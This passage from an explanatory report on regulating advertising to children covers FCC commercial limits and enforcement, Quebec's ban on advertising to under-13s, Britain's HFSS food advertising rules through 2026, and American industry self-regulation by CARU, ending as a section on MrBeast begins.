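The FCC depends mainly on stations to report their own violations. When a station applies to renew its licence, it must certify that it kept to the limits or explain why it did not. A station that lies can face a larger fine or lose its licence. GAO found that this system revealed about 7,000 violations at more than 600 stations in the renewal rounds that began in 1996 and 2004. Of these, 5,332 were for running too many minutes of commercials and 847 were for other advertising problems, such as host-selling. The rest mostly concerned missing paperwork. Fines totalled almost $3 million, or a little over $400 per violation, though many stations received only a written reprimand.

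From 2000 to 2004 the FCC also watched some programmes itself, checking about 25 stations a year for two to four hours each. It found one violation in roughly 250 to 500 hours of viewing, so broadcast stations were probably keeping to the advertising limits fairly well by then.

No cable operator had ever reported a violation. Cable companies do not go through the same licence renewal, so nobody asks them to certify anything. When the FCC included cable in its checks in 2003, it found two networks breaking the rules in more than 85 million homes. Nickelodeon had exceeded the time limit 591 times, adding more than 1,000 half-minute commercials. ABC Family had broken the content rules 31 times in about a year by showing a forbidden commercial. In 2004 Viacom agreed to pay $1 million for Nickelodeon's violations, and Disney agreed to pay $500,000 for ABC Family's. Viacom paid roughly $1,700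 for each time Nickelodeon exceeded the limit, while Disney paid roughly $16,000 for each forbidden commercial, in line with the FCC's policy of treating program-length commercials as a much more serious offence.

The FCC stopped its checks after 2004 because they had found few violations and it needed the staff elsewhere. GAO criticised this in 2011, noting that a self-regulatory body had found an apparent cable violation in 2006 that a senior FCC official had not heard of. The FCC replied that it had already planned new audits, according to Next TV's *FCC Revives Commercial Ad Limit Audits for Cable, Satellite*, and GAO later marked its recommendation as carried out.

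Although compliance was good, children's exposure to advertising fell only slightly between 1977 and 2004. The Act limits commercials per hour but not the number of hours. Television had two channels mostly for children in 1990 and at least eight in 2010, six of them with commercials, so a child could see far more advertising without any channel breaking the rules. The Act also does not cover television programmes that children watch on computers or phones, or characters that sell inside apps.

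### The Hot Wheels fines

In November and December 2018, a commercial for a toy, the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage, ran 11 times during eight half-hour episodes of *Team Hot Wheels*. Sinclair, one of the largest American station owners, had supplied the programme and its commercials to its own stations and to others. It had noted that the commercial should not run with Hot Wheels programming, but the instruction was lost, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024). No employee noticed the error for more than a month, and Sinclair eventually reported the violation itself.

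In 2022 the FCC proposed fines in *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation*, counting each episode as one program-length commercial whether the toy was advertised in it once or twice. The agency set one fine per station, rather than multiplying its base fine of $8,000 by the number of violations, and raised it for aggravating facts. Sinclair's included 11 fines or reprimands for program-length commercials in 17 years and revenues of more than $6 billion. Its proposed fine was $32,000 for most of its stations and $2,652,000 in total. In 2024 the FCC confirmed the penalties for all 19 companies, which totaled $3,334,000.

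Brendan Carr, then one of the FCC's two Republican commissioners, dissented. According to TV Tech's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations*, he pointed out that the programme and the commercial were each lawful alone and broke the rule only in combination. He did not dispute that Sinclair had violated the rule, but he thought a brief error that the company had reported should have ended in a settlement.

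In June 2025, with Carr as chairman, the FCC settled the case. Under *In the Matter of Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC* (2025), Sinclair paid $500,000, adopted a compliance plan and had its licences renewed. The payment also settled unrelated matters, including a dispute about subtitles. Even if the whole payment is counted towards the Hot Wheels case, it comes to about $6,000 per station, less than the base fine for a single violation. Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000* (2025) quotes Christopher Terry, a professor of media law, who called it "a sweetheart deal" for a repeat offender friendly to President Trump. Broadcast lawyers offered a different explanation, that companies often settle old cases before they buy or sell stations.

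The FCC has continued to bring such cases, and they keep ending in settlements. In 2025, the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision agreed to pay $300,000 to settle with the FCC over the commercial limits. Butts (2026) reported on 1 December 2026, in *Entravision Settles with FCC Over Kidvid Violations*, that the agency would drop an investigation of Entravision, another broadcaster, in exchange for compliance measures.

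### Why minutes were easier to check

Stations sell commercials by length, so they already record how many seconds they ran and when. To check the limit, the station or the FCC adds up the entries for each hour. Self-reporting was workable because this check requires no interpretation and a station can find its own violations in its files, even years later.

Station records do not show when selling is blended into a program. To decide whether a cartoon exists to sell a toy, a regulator would need to see the contracts between the toy maker, the producer and the station, and then judge a creative work by its purpose, which the FCC feared would conflict with the First Amendment. The 1991 definition relied on scheduling instead, which is easier to check but still requires somebody to know what is in each commercial. An entry for a 30-second Game Boy commercial does not show the letters on the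 screen. Stations reported few host-selling and similar violations, perhaps as much because they are hard to spot as because they were rare.

Rostron proposed that the FCC give stations a free hand at first, then review how they had handled commercialism at licence renewal, considering the producer's intent and any barter or profit-sharing with advertisers. This would have covered the toy cartoons, but it would also have left stations guessing for years whether a programme was acceptable. The FCC has been slow even with simple cases. It took more than six years to settle with Sinclair over the Hot Wheels commercial, though nobody denied that the commercial broke the rule.

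## Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13

Quebec adopted a ban much like the one the FTC abandoned, and it is still in force. Quebec's legislature passed a new Consumer Protection Act in December 1978, eight months after the FTC published its proposals, and the ban took effect on 30 April 1980. It replaced a broadcasters' code that Canadian stations had to follow as a condition of their licences, according to a joint federal and provincial report (Government of Canada, 1986). The code required truthful claims about a product's size, speed and durability, prohibited the use of characters from children's programmes to promote products, and recommended against advertising to preschoolers. The other provinces kept the code, so researchers can compare Quebec with Ontario.

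### How the law identifies advertising to children

Section 248 of the Act prohibits commercial advertising directed at anyone under 13, in any medium, except where regulations allow it. It applies to whoever prepares, publishes or broadcasts the advertisement, so an advertising agency can be liable as well as the manufacturer. Section 249 lists three factors that help decide whom an advertisement is directed at:

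- the nature and intended purpose of the product
- the manner of presentation
- the time and place at which the advertisement appears

The Office de la protection du consommateur, which enforces the ban, rephrases the ban's criteria as three questions in its guide for advertisers, *Publicité destinée aux enfants de moins de 13 ans* (2012): Does the product appeal to children? Did the advertiser design the message to attract them? Are children present when and where it appears?

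The food company Saputo's promotion of its Igor muffins is an easy case. According to the trade site Just Food, the muffins were shaped like a gorilla, which makes them attractive to children. Saputo promoted them with a dancing gorilla, which would persuade few adults to buy a muffin. It advertised online and in daycare centres, where the children are all well under 13. All three factors point to children, and Saputo pleaded guilty.

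If Saputo had advertised a plain muffin during the evening news, with a father praising its price, the advertisement would almost certainly have been lawful. The dancing gorilla, shown in a break during a film that whole families watch, is harder to judge. Under section 249, running an advertisement in a programme for adults or for all ages does not create a presumption that it is not directed at children, so Saputo could not rely on the film's audience alone.

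This approach avoids part of the audience problem that defeated the FTC staff. Quebec judges each advertisement, so a car commercial can run during a cartoon if nothing in it is designed to attract children. But the Office's guidelines reintroduced audience shares. *Broadcast Television Is Not Dead* (Potvin Kent, Soares Guimaraes and colleagues, 2023) describes the ban as applying only where children under 13 make up at least 15% of the audience, a figure that does not appear in the statute. Suppose a talent show has a million viewers, of whom 100,000 are children, and a cartoon has 60,000, of whom 40,000 are children. The threshold covers the cartoon but not the talent show, even though more than twice as many children watch the talent show.

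The regulations also exempt some settings from the ban. *Advertising*, an article by the Quebec consumer group Option consommateurs, lists shop windows, displays, containers, packaging, children's magazines and advertisements for children's shows. Advertisers must still follow conditions in these settings, such as not directly urging a child to buy. A cereal company can therefore put a box designed for children on a shelf at their eye level, even though it cannot run a cartoon commercial for them.

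### Irwin Toy and the standard of proof

The toy maker Irwin Toy asked the courts to declare sections 248 and 249 invalid. It lost at trial but won in the Quebec Court of Appeal, which held that the ban violated freedom of expression. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989) and upheld the ban by three votes to two.

The company argued in part that only the federal government may regulate television. The judges answered that Quebec had regulated advertising in every medium, which made the law a consumer protection measure and so a provincial matter. Advertisers could also follow both the provincial ban and the federal broadcasting rules.

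Freedom of expression was the harder question. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature exempt a statute from certain rights for five years at a time, but Quebec's exemption had expired in June 1987. All five judges agreed that advertising is expression and that the ban restricted it. However, the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them.

Quebec's best evidence on children's vulnerability was the US FTC staff's 1981 report, which concluded that children aged 6 and under could not evaluate a commercial. The majority inferred that television advertising directed at young children is "per se manipulative", because it addresses people who will always believe it. The staff's finding did not cover children aged 7 to 12, whom the ban also protects. The majority accepted that the evidence on them was weaker, but held that a legislature need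 only use reasonable judgement in deciding whom to protect. Later research on 11- and 12-year-olds supports Quebec's age limit more strongly than the evidence available in 1989 did.

The majority required little proof that a total ban was necessary. It let Quebec rely on studies published after the Act was passed, so long as the province did not invent a new purpose for the Act. The judges acknowledged that less intrusive options existed, but thought these served more modest aims. They would not "take a restrictive approach to social science evidence" or insist on the least ambitious measure where a legislature was protecting a vulnerable group. An American court applying the *Central Hudson* test would probably have been less deferential.

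Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, dissented. He agreed that children's welfare was an important aim, but thought nobody had shown that advertising put it at risk. He also thought that a total ban below an arbitrary age made no attempt at proportionality. His point about the evidence of harm has some merit, since the FTC staff had also found that evidence thin. But the majority did not need it, because they treated the manipulation of children as a wrong in itself. On that view, a commercial is unfair to a child who cannot help believing it, even if nobody buys her the toy.

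### Toys, cereal and fast food

American stations near the border broadcast into Montreal, and Quebec has no power over them. *A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children* (Goldberg, 1990) used these broadcasts to study the ban. English-speaking children in Montreal watched much more American children's television than French-speaking children did, so they still saw the commercials that the law had removed from local stations. The English-speaking children also recognised more of the toys on the market and reported more children's cereals at home.

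The two groups also differ in culture, and French-speaking families might have bought fewer sugary cereals anyway. Goldberg therefore compared children within each language group and found that those who watched more American children's television knew more toys and had more of the cereals. This makes culture a less likely explanation. But parents who allow more television may also allow more sugary cereal, and without data from before 1980, nobody can check whether the gap already existed.

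Old, well-known cereal brands hold a larger share of the market in Quebec than in provinces that allow advertising to children, and newer brands hold a smaller share, as one would expect if children in Quebec hear less about new products. This also means that the ban protects established companies from competition.

In *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children*, Dhar and Baylis (2011) used household surveys from 1984 to 1992 to measure the ban's effect on fast-food spending. They compared French-speaking Quebec households with children, which the ban was most likely to affect, with families in Ontario. To separate the ban's effect from other differences between the provinces, they also used households that the ban should hardly affect, such as those without children, to estimate those differences and subtract them. They found that the ban reduced the likelihood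 that an affected household bought fast food in a given week by 13%, and estimated that it reduced total spending by about US$88 million a year.

This is the best evidence that the ban changed what families bought, and the method is stronger than Goldberg's. Its weakness is that the surveys began four years after the ban, so the estimate depends on the comparison households accounting for every other reason why French-speaking parents might have bought less fast food than English-speaking ones.

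### What Quebec children still see

Potvin Kent and colleagues measured how much food advertising children aged 2 to 11 saw on television in 2019. Their data came from panels of 175 children in Toronto and 86 English-speaking and 92 French-speaking children in Montreal, who wore devices that recorded what they watched. The researchers looked at the ten stations most popular with each group, and separately at stations with many programmes for children or teenagers.

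| Food advertisements seen per child in 2019 | Toronto | Montreal, English | Montreal, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most popular stations | 1,486 | 1,368 | 1,620 |
| Fast food, on those ten stations | 671 | 551 | 583 |
| With child-appealing characters, on those ten stations | 392 | 423 | 191 |
| Average per child-appealing station | 84 | 85 | 44 |

French-speaking children saw the most food advertising overall, although their stations broadcast the fewest food advertisements. Much of it reached them on general-audience channels such as TVA, which accounted for 452 of the 1,620 advertisements. On stations meant for children and teenagers, however, they saw about half as many advertisements per station as the two English-speaking groups. The difference was largest for breakfast foods, mostly cereal. Even after the researchers adjusted for the smaller number of French stations, French-speaking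 children saw about 30 breakfast food advertisements a year on these stations, compared with almost 119 for each English-speaking group.

The ban seems to have changed the style of advertising on French-language television too. French-speaking children saw less than half as many advertisements with child-appealing characters as English-speaking children in the same city. They also saw fewer that used teenage language, music or humour, although the ban does not cover these techniques. Potvin Kent and colleagues suggest that companies are being cautious, but French-language advertising may just have a different style. The researchers had only averages, so they could not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

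English-speaking children in Montreal got little benefit from the law. They watched the same five child-appealing channels as children in Toronto, with the same 319,009 food advertisements over the year. Researchers call this a "leaky border", and it occurs within Canada as well as across the American border. A province can restrict its own advertisers while a tenth of its children, or a particular language group, still watch channels made under another jurisdiction's rules.

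### Why the studies point in different directions

Dhar and Baylis found that families bought less fast food, while Potvin Kent and colleagues found that French-speaking children saw plenty of fast-food advertising. Both findings can be right, since the data are nearly three decades apart and children's viewing and the fast-food business changed a good deal in that time. The first study also measured purchases, while the second measured exposure to advertising. The 2019 figures count every commercial equally, although one that offers a toy with a meal may be more likely to make a child ask for the meal than one that tells adults about a discount.

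Potvin Kent and colleagues also chose stations in a way that favours general-audience channels, where the ban has the least effect. They picked the ten most popular stations between 6.30 and 11 p.m., when children often watch with their parents, and counted advertisements on them around the clock. Two earlier studies followed children's own choices more closely. *Food marketing on children's television in two different policy environments* (Kent, Wanless and Dubois, 2009) and *A Nutritional Comparison of Foods and Beverages Marketed to Children* (Potvin Kent, Dubois and Wanless) used seven-day viewing diaries from 428 children aged 10 to 12 in Ontario and Quebec and analysed 90 hours of the programmes they preferred. The foods advertised to the Quebec children were only marginally healthier, but companies used fewer techniques that appeal to children, particularly on French-language stations.

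None of the television studies covers the exempt settings. Children in Quebec who no longer see cereal commercials still see the boxes in shops, and nobody has measured how much advertising moved to the exempt settings after 1980.

Health researchers tend to judge the ban by whether children see less advertising for unhealthy food. In all three groups, more than 90% of the food advertisements that Potvin Kent and colleagues could classify were for unhealthy products, though they could classify only about half. But Quebec's legislators wanted to reduce commercial pressure on children, and the ban covers advertisements for carrots as well as chocolate bars. Britain later based its television limits on a food's nutrients. The Quebec ban has achieved its own aim reasonably well on French-language children's television and much less well elsewhere.

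### Enforcement

Cases usually begin with a complaint from a consumer or an association to the Office de la protection du consommateur, which can give priority to complaints about advertising to children. In September 2010 a public health coalition complained about a television commercial for Maple Leaf's Top Dogs sausages. The Office brought charges, and the company pleaded guilty in June 2012, according to Coalition Poids' *Publicité aux enfants : Maple Leaf plaide coupable* (2012). That took 21 months, much less than the Hot Wheels case, but a commercial usually finishes its run within weeks.

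Maple Leaf's guilty plea was one of seven on a list that the Office de la protection du consommateur released, covering 2009 to 2015. McDonald's had advertised during a children's film programme, Burger King had offered toys with meals, and Coca-Cola had put Fanta branding in a water game at La Ronde, an amusement park. Four of the seven cases date from the first seven months of 2009, and only three from the next six years.

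The fines were small for companies of that size. Just Food reported that Saputo faced as much as C$60,000 for up to 30 alleged violations, or C$2,000 each, close to what Viacom paid per breach in the Nickelodeon case. Small fines may explain why some companies were charged again. Between May 2020 and May 2023, the Office de la protection du consommateur sent 24 reminder letters and one notice of infraction about the ban. It also announced a voluntary undertaking from the Montreal Canadiens hockey club and charges against Kellogg and General Mills, both of which had pleaded guilty in earlier cases. *The Québec Consumer Protection Act*, by the law firm Stikeman Elliott, explains that Quebec has since raised the fines and added administrative penalties. The administrative penalties are for objectively observable breaches, which hardly describes breaches judged by the ban's three-factor test,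 so the higher fines probably matter more here.

Parents can also sue. In November 2018 the Quebec Superior Court allowed a father, Antonio Bramante, to bring a class action against McDonald's over Happy Meals and their toys, on behalf of people who had bought them for children under 13. At that stage a court decides only whether a claim is arguable. But a class action is a bigger threat to a company than a fine of a few thousand dollars, because it can combine claims from thousands of customers and the Act allows punitive damages.

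The ban has covered the internet without amendment. Larose (2013), in *Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky*, points out that legislators had television and print in mind but wrote a rule that applies to any medium. In 2009, General Mills pleaded guilty over its Lucky Charms website, which any complainant or inspector could visit. By contrast, an advertisement in a personalised feed may appear only to the children it was chosen for, and those under 13 are unlikely to report it to Quebec's consumer protection office.

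## Food advertising restrictions in Britain

Quebec's ban covers almost anything sold to children, but British television rules restrict advertising for certain foods. Since 2007 Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, has barred advertisements for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar (HFSS) during programmes that appeal to under-16s, though toy makers may still advertise during them.

The government asked Ofcom to look at food advertising in December 2003 because childhood obesity was rising. Sonia Livingstone, who reviewed the research for the regulator, found that television had small measured effects on children's diets. Some estimates attributed about 2% of the variation in food choice or obesity to television, though she thought even that could add appreciably to the number of obese children. Ofcom decided that banning all food advertising would be disproportionate. It also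 rejected a ban before 9 p.m. and voluntary self-regulation, the approach American food companies were taking.

Ofcom's *Television Advertising of Food and Drink Products to Children* (2007) sets out rules that barred broadcasters from showing HFSS advertisements in or around programmes made for children, or around other programmes "of particular appeal" to children under 16. This removed the advertisements from children's channels altogether. HFSS advertisements aimed at children of primary school age or younger could not use celebrities, licensed characters, promotional offers or health claims. The scheduling limits applied from April 2007 to programmes that appealed to 4- to 9-year-olds, and from January 2008 to those that appealed to 4- to 15-year-olds. Children's channels had until January 2009 to remove all HFSS advertising.

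To decide which foods to restrict, Ofcom used a score that the Food Standards Agency, a government body, had finished in 2005. A product gains points for the energy, saturated fat, sugar and salt in 100 grams, and loses points for fruit, vegetables and nuts, fibre and protein. CAP and BCAP's *Mark up of final revisions to the proposed implementation guidance*, by the committees that write Britain's advertising codes, gives the cut-offs as 4 points for a food and 1 for a drink. If a cereal gains 10 points and loses 7, it scores 3 and its maker can advertise it during cartoons. If it loses only 6, it scores 4 and the restrictions apply. Adding a little fibre can therefore free a product from the restrictions, which gives companies a reason to improve a recipe, but only enough to get under the cut-off.

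### How a family show escapes

Ofcom measured "particular appeal" with an audience index, which is the share of a programme's viewers who are aged 4 to 15, divided by that age group's share of the population and multiplied by 100. A programme with an index of 120 or more, meaning that children are at least 20% more common in its audience than in the country, cannot carry HFSS advertisements. Children of this age made up about 16% of the national viewing panel described in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children* (Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2012), so the rule applies once children are about 19% of a programme's audience.

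In October 2006 the consumer group Which? checked the proposed rule against two weeks of viewing. More than 1.1 million children watched *Ant and Dec's Saturday Night Takeaway*, a family entertainment show, but the rule would not have covered it, according to a copy of a BBC report on News Sniffer. Suppose that 7 million people watched. Children would have been 15.7% of the audience, the index would have been 98, and a crisp maker could have advertised in every break. If 1.5 million of the adults had not watched, the same children would have been 20% of the audience, the index would have been 125, and the rule would have banned the crisp advertisements. The most-watched programme that the rule did cover, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, had 170,000 child viewers and ranked only 27th.

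So a programme's status depends on how many adults are watching, even though their number makes no difference to the child. The index also disadvantages small channels. Music broadcasters complained to Ofcom that they would lose HFSS advertising around programmes watched by a few thousand children, while *Coronation Street*, a soap opera watched by more than 750,000, would keep it. Just Food reported that when Which? repeated its check in 2008, the rules covered none of the five programmes with the largest audiences of under-16s and only four of the top 20.

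Ofcom's *Impact Assessment Food Advertising to Children* (2007) concedes that the index does not target the programmes with the largest child audiences, because those often have very large adult audiences too. Ofcom wanted to limit the effect on adults, who can judge the claims for themselves. It estimated that under the chosen rule adults would miss 1.4 viewings of an HFSS advertisement for every one that a child missed, and that a ban before 9 p.m. would have been far more intrusive. The FTC's staff gave up when they met this difficulty in 1981, but Ofcom accepted a partial rule, which it forecast would cut the HFSS advertisements seen by 4- to 15-year-olds by 41%.

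### Did children see fewer advertisements?

Ofcom's final review, published in 2010, found that children saw 37% less advertising for food high in fat, salt or sugar (HFSS) in 2009 than in 2005. According to Just Food, the fall was 52% for children aged 4 to 9 but only 22% for those aged 10 to 15. FoodNavigator's *Children seeing fewer 'high fat' food adverts, says UK watchdog* (2010) reports that the review also found much less HFSS advertising that used cartoon characters and similar techniques, although celebrity endorsements continued. Campaigners complained that the overall fall was smaller than forecast.

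Adams and colleagues at Newcastle University found no fall. They combined viewing records with data on all of the more than one million advertisements broadcast in one region of England in a week before the rules and a week after.

| | Ofcom's final review | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | 2005 and 2009 | One week in October 2006 and one in July 2009 |
| What they measured | Number of HFSS advertisements seen | HFSS food's share of all advertising viewed, by time |
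| Result for ages 4 to 15 | Down 37% | 6.1% before, 7.0% after |

The Newcastle team found no statistically significant change in children's exposure, though its raw counts suggest a small rise. Among viewers of all ages, HFSS food's share of advertising time rose from 5.7% to 8.7%. Broadcasters were following the rules. Among the products the team could identify in the restricted slots, it found only one broadcast of an HFSS advertisement, which hardly anybody watched.

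Both results can be right, partly because the number of HFSS advertisements children see can fall while their share of all advertisements stays the same. If a child sees 100 advertisements a week, 6 of them for HFSS food, and later sees 50, 3 of them for HFSS food, the number has halved but the share is still 6%. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the children in the Newcastle data watched more advertising in the second week than in the first.

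The starting dates probably matter more. Ofcom measured from 2005, before it had proposed any restrictions. By the Newcastle team's first week, in October 2006, Ofcom had been consulting on restrictions for seven months, and broadcasters soon told it that food advertisers were already cutting back on small channels. Some of the fall that Ofcom found may have happened before that week. The team's two weeks also fell in different seasons, and one large campaign could have distorted either.

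Adams and colleagues thought Ofcom's results were unlikely to be valid, because Ofcom had identified HFSS products differently before and after the rules and had not used nutritional data for each product. Their own data were more specific, but they had to estimate the nutritional content for almost half of the food advertisements. Ofcom's full-year data are probably better for judging whether children saw fewer HFSS advertisements than in 2005, and the Newcastle study is probably better for judging where the advertisements went.

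That study's results suggest that companies moved HFSS advertisements to times and channels that the rules did not cover, and perhaps online. Ofcom's 2008 interim review had already found more spending after 6 p.m., although HFSS advertisements between 6 and 9 p.m. had fallen by an estimated 29%, according to Marketing Week's *Kids see less “junk food” ads, says Ofcom*. The smaller fall among 10- to 15-year-olds also fits this explanation, since older children probably watch more programmes made for adults.

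The later decline in children's exposure is harder to attribute to the rules. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that children saw 12.4 HFSS advertisements a week on television in 2016 and 8 in 2018, but that their exposure to all food advertising on television had halved in the decade to 2018. Meanwhile, spending on online food and drink advertising rose by 450% between 2010 and 2017, according to the UK government.

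Chile got better results from a similar rule. It banned advertisements for unhealthy food from programmes where under-14s were at least 20% of the audience, and children's exposure to them fell by 44% to 58%, according to *Associations between exposure to advertising of foods high in fats*. Another evaluation, *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*, found that these advertisements fell by 42% across television in the first year, and fell further once Chile banned them between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The first fall was just as large after 10 p.m., when few children's programmes are on, so companies were probably cutting back generally. Chile introduced warning labels on these foods at the same time, so the advertising rule may not explain the whole decline.

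### The London transport ban

In February 2019 Transport for London, which runs the capital's Underground and buses, stopped accepting advertisements for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar (HFSS). Food companies that wanted to keep advertising had to promote a healthier product, not just their brand.

Yau, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *PLOS Medicine*, compared the grocery records of nearly 2,000 households in London and the north of England. They estimated that the average London household bought about 1,000 fewer calories a week from HFSS products than it would have without the ban, a reduction of 6.7%. The estimated reduction for chocolate and sweets was about 19%.

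Critics object that the reduction is relative to a forecast, so Londoners did not necessarily buy less than before. The forecast relied on the northern households, so it would be wrong if shopping in the north had changed for reasons that did not apply in London. The researchers also did not know which households used the network, and their records covered food that people took home, not snacks eaten on the way. A fall of almost a fifth in chocolate purchases seems large for a ban on posters. But the study had purchase records from before the ban, which the studies of Quebec lacked.

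### The 2026 rules

Since 5 January 2026, television channels and on-demand services that Ofcom regulates may not advertise an identifiable "less healthy" product between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and nobody may pay to advertise one online at any hour (CAP and BCAP, *Implementation of the “less healthy” food and drink product advertising restrictions*, 2025). These restrictions apply whoever is watching, so a crisp advertisement in a Saturday evening family show now breaks the rules if it runs before 9 p.m., even if many of the viewers are adults.

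A product counts as less healthy if it fails the nutrient score and belongs to one of 13 categories, such as crisps, sweets, breakfast cereals and pizza. Firms with fewer than 250 employees are exempt. The online ban covers only paid advertising, so a company can still promote its chocolate on its own website and app or by email. The new rules do not cover posters either. The older rules, including the audience index, still apply where the new ones do not.

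The government expects the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from British children's diets. That is about 600 calories a year for each of roughly 12 million children, or less than two a day.

Ministers first proposed the rules in 2018. In 2021 the UK government planned to introduce them at the end of 2022, but later moved the date to January 2024, then October 2025 and finally January 2026. *Mind the gaps*, a report by the British innovation foundation Nesta, counts eight consultations and four delays, and says the policy became narrower over that time. For example, the government dropped the proposed limits on companies' unpaid online promotion in 2021 after industry objected.

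The last delay was over brand advertising. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) handles complaints and refers companies to Ofcom if they refuse to comply. In early 2025 it suggested that an advertisement might break the rules without showing a product, if the brand was synonymous with unhealthy food. Companies threatened legal challenges, according to The Grocer. The government postponed the rules again and wrote an exemption for brand advertising into law, while advertisers and broadcasters agreed to comply voluntarily from October 2025.

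The UK government's *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions* (2025) explains that the ASA first asks whether people could reasonably identify an advertisement as being for a less healthy product. If so, the exemption still allows it if it promotes a company or a range of products and does not depict a specific less healthy product through a picture, name, logo, character or other branding. A confectioner can show its name, its colours and a happy family in a commercial, provided no particular chocolate bar appears. The ASA must judge the content of the advertisement and ignore what viewers associate with the brand.

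The government did not want to label whole brands unhealthy, and hoped that companies would use the freedom to promote healthier products. An earlier dispute shows why labelling a whole brand might be a concern. Kellogg's had advertised Coco Pops Granola, which was not an HFSS product, around children's programmes. The ASA at first treated this as advertising for the whole Coco Pops brand, which included HFSS cereals, and reversed its ruling only after Ofcom disagreed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A rule that restricts advertising for a healthier product because of its brand name gives a company less reason to make one. But the exemption does not require commercials to show a healthier product, as the London transport ban does, and a commercial showing only a logo may still make a child want the brand's usual product.

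Nesta estimates that the restrictions affect 8% of British spending on food and drink advertising, and that the figure could fall to about 1% once companies move money into brand advertising and posters. Brand advertising already accounts for 36% of the total. Spending on outdoor advertising grew from £197 million in 2004 to £651 million in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The 1% figure is a forecast of how companies will respond, and it measures spending rather than how much of the advertising children see. There is little good evidence on how much brand advertising increases food consumption, though Nesta thinks it probably has some effect.

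### The first year

In July 2026 the ASA announced six rulings under the new restrictions and banned advertisements by Mars and by Morley's, a fried chicken chain (West, *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley's under new HFSS rules*, 2026). The Mars case tested the limits of the brand exemption because it involved a brand character (Bhowmik, *M&M's character infringes UK food advert rules*, 2026). The government had said that a character is exempt only if it represents a company or range and not a specific less healthy product. M&M's characters are sweets with faces, so this was an easier case than a mascot that looks nothing like the food. On 2 December Bhowmik reported that Mars had broken the rules a second time (*Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules*, 2026).

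Advertisers seem to have changed what they show. The advertising technology company XR found substantially fewer identifiable less healthy products in British Christmas campaigns, and more celebrities, according to Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026). Companies would remove these products to comply with the law, but also to use the brand exemption, so the finding does not show that children see less food marketing.

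The nutrient score also lets through foods that many people would call unhealthy. *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026), by the campaign group Obesity Health Alliance, examines the food advertisements shown before 9 p.m. during the final of *Britain's Got Talent*, a family talent show. Seven identifiable products in the restricted categories, including burgers and crisps, passed the current score, which dates from 2004–05. Six would fail an updated version that the government published in January 2026 but has not yet applied to advertising. The report covers only one evening's television, and the group estimated the scores from public information. By October the government was late in responding to its consultation on whether to switch.

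## Self-regulation by the American advertising industry

The United States relies heavily on voluntary codes to regulate advertising to children, an approach Ofcom considered and rejected for food advertising. The First Amendment and the 1980 limit on the FTC's powers leave the government little room to regulate. The main code belongs to the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), which the advertising industry founded in 1974, the year the FCC told stations to limit commercials in children's programmes.

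BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs several self-regulation schemes, now operates CARU. Its 28 corporate supporters include Mattel, Disney, Google and Microsoft, according to BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU)*. They also include McDonald's, Burger King and General Mills, all of which Quebec has prosecuted under its ban.

### How CARU handles a case

CARU's guidelines require advertising to children in every medium to be truthful, easy to recognise as advertising, and free of manipulative pressure to buy. The guidelines used to protect mainly children under 12. A revision that took effect in 2022 extended them to children under 13 (BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Issues Revised Guidelines for Responsible Advertising to Children*), so they do not cover the 13-year-old who asks a chatbot about her skin.

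Most of the cases described here began with CARU's own monitoring of websites, apps and videos. A company can also challenge a competitor's advertising, for $2,500 if it is a BBB National Programs partner and $6,000 if it is not. CARU writes to the advertiser, considers its reply and publishes a summary of the decision, usually with a statement from the company. The advertiser can appeal the decision. Only subscribers can read the full text.

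CARU cannot impose fines or order a company to do anything, but if a company refuses to take part in a review or rejects the recommendations, CARU can refer it to a regulator, usually the FTC, and announce the referral. In 2012 it reviewed the packaging of an inflatable pool, which pictured four young children playing in the water, and asked the maker to show an adult supervising them. The company took part in the review but declined to change the packaging, and CARU referred the case to the FTC (BBB National Programs' *CARU Refers Toy Quest Advertising to FTC for Further Review* (2012)).

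A company can also ignore CARU's questions. Genesis Toys sold My Friend Cayla, a doll that used a phone app to answer children's questions. In December 2016 advocacy groups complained to the FTC that Cayla recorded children's voices and sent them to a software company that also sold products to police and the military, according to Fortune's *Privacy Groups Claim These Popular Dolls Spy on Kids* (2016). CARU asked Genesis whether parents had consented and whether the words "Kid Safe Internet" on the packaging were deceptive. Genesis did not reply substantively to the first letter or to a follow-up. CARU referred the company to the FTC in July 2017 (BBB National Programs' *CARU Refers Genesis Toys, Maker of Cayla 'Connected' Doll, to FTC* (2017)), seven months after the advocates had complained to the agency.

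The best evidence on what a referral achieves comes from the National Advertising Division (NAD), CARU's sister unit for advertising in general. FTC staff first encourage the company to return to the self-regulator, and many companies do, according to the National Law Review. In one case a drinks-bottle company agreed to cooperate within about a month of its referral, and the FTC closed the matter (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, an advertising law firm). If the company still refuses, the FTC applies its own legal standards. CARU's guidelines are stricter than the law in places, so a company that breaks only the guidelines can refuse without much legal risk. The pool box may well have been such a case.

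### The MrBeast decision

Jimmy Donaldson, known online as MrBeast, has a YouTube channel with more than 400 million subscribers. His chocolate brand, Feastables, had revenue of more than $215 million in 2024. CARU looked into both after its own monitoring raised concerns, and published its conclusions in September 2025 in BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Recommends MrBeastYouTube, LLC and Feastables Improve Ad Disclosures*.

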